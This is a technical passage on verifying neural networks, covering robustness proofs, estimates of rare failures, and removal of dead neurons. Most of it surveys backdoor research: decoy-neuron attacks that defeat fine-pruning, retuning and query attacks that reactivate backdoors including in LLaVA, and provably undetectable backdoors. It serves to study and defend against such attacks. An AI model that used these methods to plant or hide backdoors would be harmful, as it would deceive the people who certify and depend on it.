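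### Properties that nobody can write down

"The intruder is directly ahead" is easy to state as a range of distances and angles. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian or show a runway, so no verifier, however fast, can prove that a network recognizes pedestrians.

The usual substitute is local robustness. A person labels one picture, and the verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. For the vision transformers, this amount is one brightness step out of 255. Each picture has 3,072 color values, so a single proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, different pictures. To a person they all look the same, so the proof does not cover visible changes such as a pedestrian wearing a different coat.

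Such a proof also doesn't exclude a backdoor like the white square that made a digit network output "7". The region includes only slight changes to each pixel, and the square changes a few pixels by much more. A developer could prove a property about white squares in that corner, but would have to think of that trigger first.

Some researchers define the region with a second network that generates pictures. In one benchmark, the generator has only five inputs: the distance to a car and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly from the generated pictures, and the best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances. In another benchmark, a similar generator supplies views of a taxiway to a network that steers an aircraft, and nine tools solved all 60 instances. These properties are much more meaningful than robustness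 to slight changes in pixels. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and like a VAE, the generator may miss whatever its training data lacks.

The same problem arises with text. One benchmark takes a sentence, generates others with the same meaning, converts each one to a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that contains all the lists. The property to verify is that the network classifies every point in the box the same way. Verifiers found counterexamples for 662 of 1,080 boxes. But a box can contain points that correspond to no sentence with that meaning, or to no sentence at all, so a counterexample isn't necessarily something a user could type.

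### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Where proof is infeasible, a developer might settle for a probability. Two of the competition tools, NNV and n2v, offer a statistical guarantee for networks too large for their other methods. But random tests easily miss rare failures. Even if a million tests all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit organization, wants to estimate the rate from the weights instead. One of its researchers explains the idea in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. If the two inputs to the small network above are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the sum inside the first neuron is normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a variance of 2. A table of the normal distribution then shows that h₁ exceeds 8 about once in ten billion inputs. A million tests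 would almost certainly never show this, but the calculation requires no tests. A similar calculation gives the network's average output, which is about 0.14.

This is exact for one layer. In deeper networks, the sums are no longer normally distributed, so ARC approximates them by passing the mean, the variance and similar statistics from layer to layer. ARC reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer network more efficiently than sampling. The result applies to normally distributed inputs, and its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights.

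ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. It has no precise definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. The researcher's example is whether more of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 have an even number and 480 an odd number. Extrapolating from that sample gives an excess of 4% among all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the two kinds are equally common and unrelated, and adds only the 40 extra cases found, which gives an excess of about 0.000004%. This is a good rule for someone who suspects that a network behaves well only when tested. But the estimate depends on unproved assumptions, so unlike a sound proof, it can be badly wrong.

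The larger plan is still a research aim. ARC hopes to detect structure in a network as training creates it, use that structure to correct the estimates, calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the network until that probability is acceptably low. The main obstacle is that trained weights are not random. A backdoor, for example, is structure that makes a network unlike a typical random one. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."

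ARC also needs a description of the inputs the network will receive and a mathematical definition of a catastrophic failure. It has spent little time on either so far. An estimate doesn't need as precise a description of the inputs as a proof does, but calculating the probability of a failure still requires defining it first.

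## Counterparts of dead code in a trained network

A verifier can also prove that no input in a given region activates a particular neuron. Such a neuron is the closest thing a network has to dead code, but engineers also call neurons dead when they merely stayed inactive during testing. Certifiers worry about abilities that nobody asked for, which need not correspond to either kind of dead neuron.

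### Neurons that no input can activate

The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 3) always outputs zero when both inputs are between 0 and 1, because x₁ − x₂ − 3 is at most −2, reached at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. A developer can therefore delete the neuron without changing the network's output for any of these inputs.

The neuron stays inactive only because the inputs are limited. If a faulty sensor supplied x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0, the sum would be 2, and the networks with and without the neuron could give different outputs. Without any limits, each first-layer neuron with at least one nonzero weight would activate for some input.

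In later layers, interval bounds may be too loose to show that a neuron is always inactive. Suppose the first layer has the neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), each with a maximum of 1, and the next layer has the neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Interval bounds allow h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 to reach 0.5. But h₁ and h₂ are never positive at the same time, so h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 never exceeds −0.5 and the neuron is always inactive.

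Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, found such neurons with mixed-integer linear programming, which combines linear inequalities with yes-or-no choices. Here, the choices were whether each neuron is active. They trained digit-reading networks with two layers of ReLU neurons and allowed every pixel to take any value from 0 to 1. Some training runs used ℓ₁ regularization, which penalizes large weights. The table gives averages over 31 networks for each setting, all with 100 neurons per layer.

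| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed from first layer | Neurons removed from second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 |

The penalty makes a neuron's weights so small compared with its bias that no allowed input can activate it. Without the penalty, the networks had no removable neurons. The analysis took six to eight minutes per network, and this time roughly quadrupled each time the layers doubled in width.

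The method can also merge neurons that are always active, but every neuron removed in these experiments was inactive. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3) always equals twice ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) plus 1, so the network needs only one of these neurons if the developer adjusts the next layer. A later paper, *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025), also removes neurons that behave linearly and connects their inputs directly to the next layer.

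*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives a faster method. One input that activates a neuron and one that doesn't are enough to show that the neuron is not stable. The method first runs the network on the training images, which shows that most neurons are not stable. It then searches for an input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state they have not yet been in, and repeats this until it can prove that no input puts any of them into a new state. The neurons that remain are stable.

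This took about four seconds for a network with two layers of 100 neurons. On larger digit-reading networks, Serra and colleagues removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections, and the networks were as accurate as those trained without the penalty. They stopped at five layers of 100 neurons and two layers of 800, because by then most runs for some settings exceeded the three-hour limit. They say the method cannot be applied to very large networks.

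They also compared it with the common method of deleting the connections with the smallest weights. Some connections that could be removed without any effect had such large weights that the common method would have kept them until it had deleted 99% of the network.

These inactive neurons resemble dead code in that they have no effect under the stated conditions. Removing them makes full neuron coverage possible. In the networks trained with the weaker penalty, about 15% of the neurons could never become active, so no set of tests could have covered more than about 85%. Frankl and Weyuker dealt with unreachable code similarly.

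But unlike the 300-foot branch in the horn program, an inactive neuron isn't a sign of a programmer's mistake, and may be only a by-product of the penalty. Deleting it makes the network smaller but doesn't change the outputs, so every fault remains, including any unintended function.

### Neurons that the tests did not activate

Some input may still activate a neuron that stayed inactive in testing. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.9) is active only when x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.9. If both inputs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens 0.5% of the time, so 100 random tests have a 61% chance of never activating the neuron. If its weight in the output is 40, deleting it can change the output by up to 4.

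Serra and colleagues checked how often such a mistake would occur if developers skipped the proof and trusted the training images. Between 32% and 42% of the neurons stayed in one state on all of these images, depending on the data set. Only about 1% of those neurons changed state on the test images. This suggests that the mistake is rare on ordinary inputs, but it is little evidence about unusual inputs, because the test images come from the same collections as the training images.

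Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, removed neurons that respond only to unusual inputs, because an attacker may have planted a backdoor in them. The defender runs the network on clean inputs (those without the backdoor's trigger) and records the average activation of each neuron in one of the later layers. The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.

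They tried this on three networks with backdoors. One recognized faces but identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a particular person. Another recognized spoken digits but gave the wrong digit when the audio contained a certain noise. The third misclassified traffic signs with a sticky note on them. The first deletions affected neither the backdoor nor accuracy on clean inputs. The backdoor suddenly stopped working after the defender removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, when accuracy on clean inputs had hardly changed. Further deletions reduced that accuracy.

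Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that defeats this defense. The attacker deletes the inactive neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys. The defender's program deletes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. On the speech network, deleting neurons had reduced the earlier backdoor's success from 77% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 4%. Against the new attack, achieving the same reduction lowered accuracy by 55%.

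The final method, fine-pruning, follows the deletions with fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean inputs. Fine-tuning alone often fails because training changes a weight only if its neuron is active on some example, as in the training step worked through at the beginning. Neurons that respond only to the trigger therefore keep their weights. If the attacker has instead put the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate, fine-tuning can change them. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

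| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues warned that they could not guarantee it would work against future attacks.

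Later attacks have been harder to remove. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted eight kinds of backdoor in a network that classifies small photos, then tested four newer methods that delete suspicious neurons. The backdoors worked 99.6% of the time on average before any defense and between 15% and 55% of the time afterward, depending on the method.

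ANP, the method with the best average, reduced seven of the eight backdoors to a success rate of 12% or less, but the other, Narcissus, still worked 97.5% of the time. Narcissus plants its trigger in images that keep their correct labels, and Zhu and colleagues say ANP failed because this mixes the backdoor with the features the network uses for ordinary images. Another method, CLP, reduced the network's accuracy to 24% when used against a backdoor called Refool, which still worked every time.

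An attacker can also adapt the trigger after the defender has finished. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested this against its own defense on traffic signs. In 50% of the experiments, the adapted triggers worked at least half the time.

All these defenses need clean data, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) finds that they depend heavily on having enough of it. The choice of data can also put functions the network should keep at risk. If the clean images for the runway network include no snow, the neurons that help it find a snow-covered runway may look just like backdoor neurons.

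In software terms, a neuron that the tests didn't activate is an unresolved coverage gap. It might be dead, extraneous, or needed in a situation the tests left out. Deleting such neurons automatically is like deleting every untested line of a program without reading it. On HETE-2, that would have removed part of the code that switches to the backup magnetometer.

Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can restore a network's lost accuracy automatically by further training, whereas somebody would have to rewrite a deleted part of a conventional program by hand. This helps only if tests reveal the loss, and they won't reveal a loss of accuracy on snowy scenes if nobody has pictures of snow.

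### Abilities without neurons of their own

An ability that nobody asked for corresponds to extraneous code, like the line with the maintenance switch. But the unwanted ability may use the same neurons as the wanted ones, leaving no separate part to remove.

The decoy attack shows that this is possible. Liu and colleagues found that between 3% and 15% of the layer's neurons in the speech and traffic sign networks handled both clean inputs and the backdoor. They suggest that the two could differ in how strongly they activate a neuron, or that the trigger could suppress neurons that are normally active.

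Researchers think that something similar happens in ordinary training, without any attacker, and call it superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activations across several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several features. Suppose a ready-made network represents three features with two neurons that have no ReLU:

| Feature in the picture | First neuron | Second neuron |
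|---|---|---|
| Runway | 1 | 0 |
| Vehicle | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bird | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pattern, adds the products, and applies ReLU. A picture of a runway gives a score of 1 for "runway" and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and ReLU turns the negative scores into zero. The three features can share two neurons because they rarely appear together. When a runway and a vehicle do appear together, their patterns add up and both scores fall to 0.5.

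Now suppose the developer wants the network to recognize runways and vehicles but not birds. Deleting the second neuron leaves −0.5 for both vehicles and birds, so the network can no longer distinguish them. Deleting the first removes the runway feature but only lowers the score for birds from 1 to 0.75. Neither neuron represents only birds, so deleting neurons can't remove the bird feature alone.

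The developer could instead delete the part of the next layer that calculates the score for birds. The network would then never report a bird, but this would suppress the ability rather than remove it. The bird pattern would still be there, and somebody could restore the ability by adding that one calculation back.

A more thorough method is to subtract the component of the activations that lies along the bird pattern. Both neurons then output zero for a picture of a bird, so the next layer cannot detect it. But the scores for runways and vehicles also fall, from 1 to 0.75, because their patterns partly overlap with the bird pattern. The developer also has to know the bird pattern in advance, which is difficult for an ability that nobody knew the network had.

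### Removal or suppression

Unlearning means training a network further so that it loses a particular ability. Researchers can test whether the ability is really gone by trying to bring it back. If a little retraining restores the ability, the unlearning probably left most of it in place.

Zhu and colleagues did this with ten kinds of backdoor. In a retuning attack, they trained the repaired network for a few more rounds on data that included a small number of images with the trigger. In a query attack, they left the network unchanged and used its outputs to find small changes to the input that would reactivate the backdoor. The table gives average success rates. Before any defense, the average was 97.0%.

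| Defense | After the defense | After retuning | After the query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP, which deletes neurons | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| RNP, which deletes neurons | 27.2% | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| SAU, an unlearning method | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM, which uses reconstructed triggers | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues' own unlearning method | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
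| Unlearning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

Of the five existing methods, SAU looked best immediately after the defense and worst after retuning, so ordinary tests would have ranked the wrong method first. Whether an ability is gone or only suppressed depends on the network's structure, so two networks can give the same outputs on every input and still differ in how easily someone can restore the ability.

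Retuning may account for part of the increase by teaching the backdoor again, since success rose to 10% even after unlearning with the real trigger. But Zhu and colleagues report that networks that never had a backdoor strongly resist the same retuning, so the much larger increases for the existing methods suggest that part of the backdoor remained. The query attack can't reteach the backdoor, because it doesn't change the network. It also matters more for an aircraft, where the network's weights stay fixed in service.

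Larger models show a similar pattern. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. After fine-pruning or CLP, as few as 50 examples with the trigger made the backdoor work well again. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the study's own method, which resembles the subtraction of the bird pattern but works on the weights.

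Both studies compared existing methods with one of their own, so independent tests would be useful. Their results suggest that real removal is sometimes possible but can reduce accuracy. With BI-BAU, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. Zhu and colleagues argue that such a drop is to be expected when a backdoor shares features with the normal task, because training that erases the backdoor then interferes with the task.

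These experiments also pose an easier problem than the one a certifier faces. The researchers planted the backdoors, so they knew the trigger and could measure whether it still worked. Someone who wants to remove an ability that arose from ordinary training data may not know which inputs bring it out, and has no network that lacks the ability to use for comparison.

A suppressed ability is rather like deactivated code, but deactivated code traces to a requirement. Developers can also separately test the mechanism that keeps deactivated code from running, for instance by setting the freighter pin both ways. Unlearning spreads the mechanism over the same weights that perform the wanted functions, and the query attack shows that small changes to the input can get past it.

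### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some unintended functions may be impossible to find by any practical method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect from the network's answers, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For some simple training methods, under similar assumptions, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data.

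The result applies to coverage because any coverage measure that developers can calculate in a reasonable time is an efficient algorithm. If its score reliably differed for the network with the backdoor, it would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. This holds for extensional measures on any network. For measures based on neurons, Goldwasser and colleagues have proved it only for those simple training methods. It is an open question whether it extends to the usual ways of training large networks.

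The same problem limits formal verification. A sound verifier would never prove that a network with such a backdoor is safe from it. If a fast verifier could prove this for the honestly trained network, it would distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore almost always fail to give an answer for networks of this kind, even when there is no backdoor. A slow verifier might still succeed, because the theorem limits only efficient methods.

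The theorem is about a deliberate attacker, so it doesn't show that accidental functions are equally hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished network, for example by requiring proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers. That is harder if the customer relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computers.

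In a conventional program, an attacker could hide a function behind a password and store the password in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse. The tests would almost certainly never include the password, and an analyst could not work it out from the code. But the coverage report would still show that the hidden function had never run.
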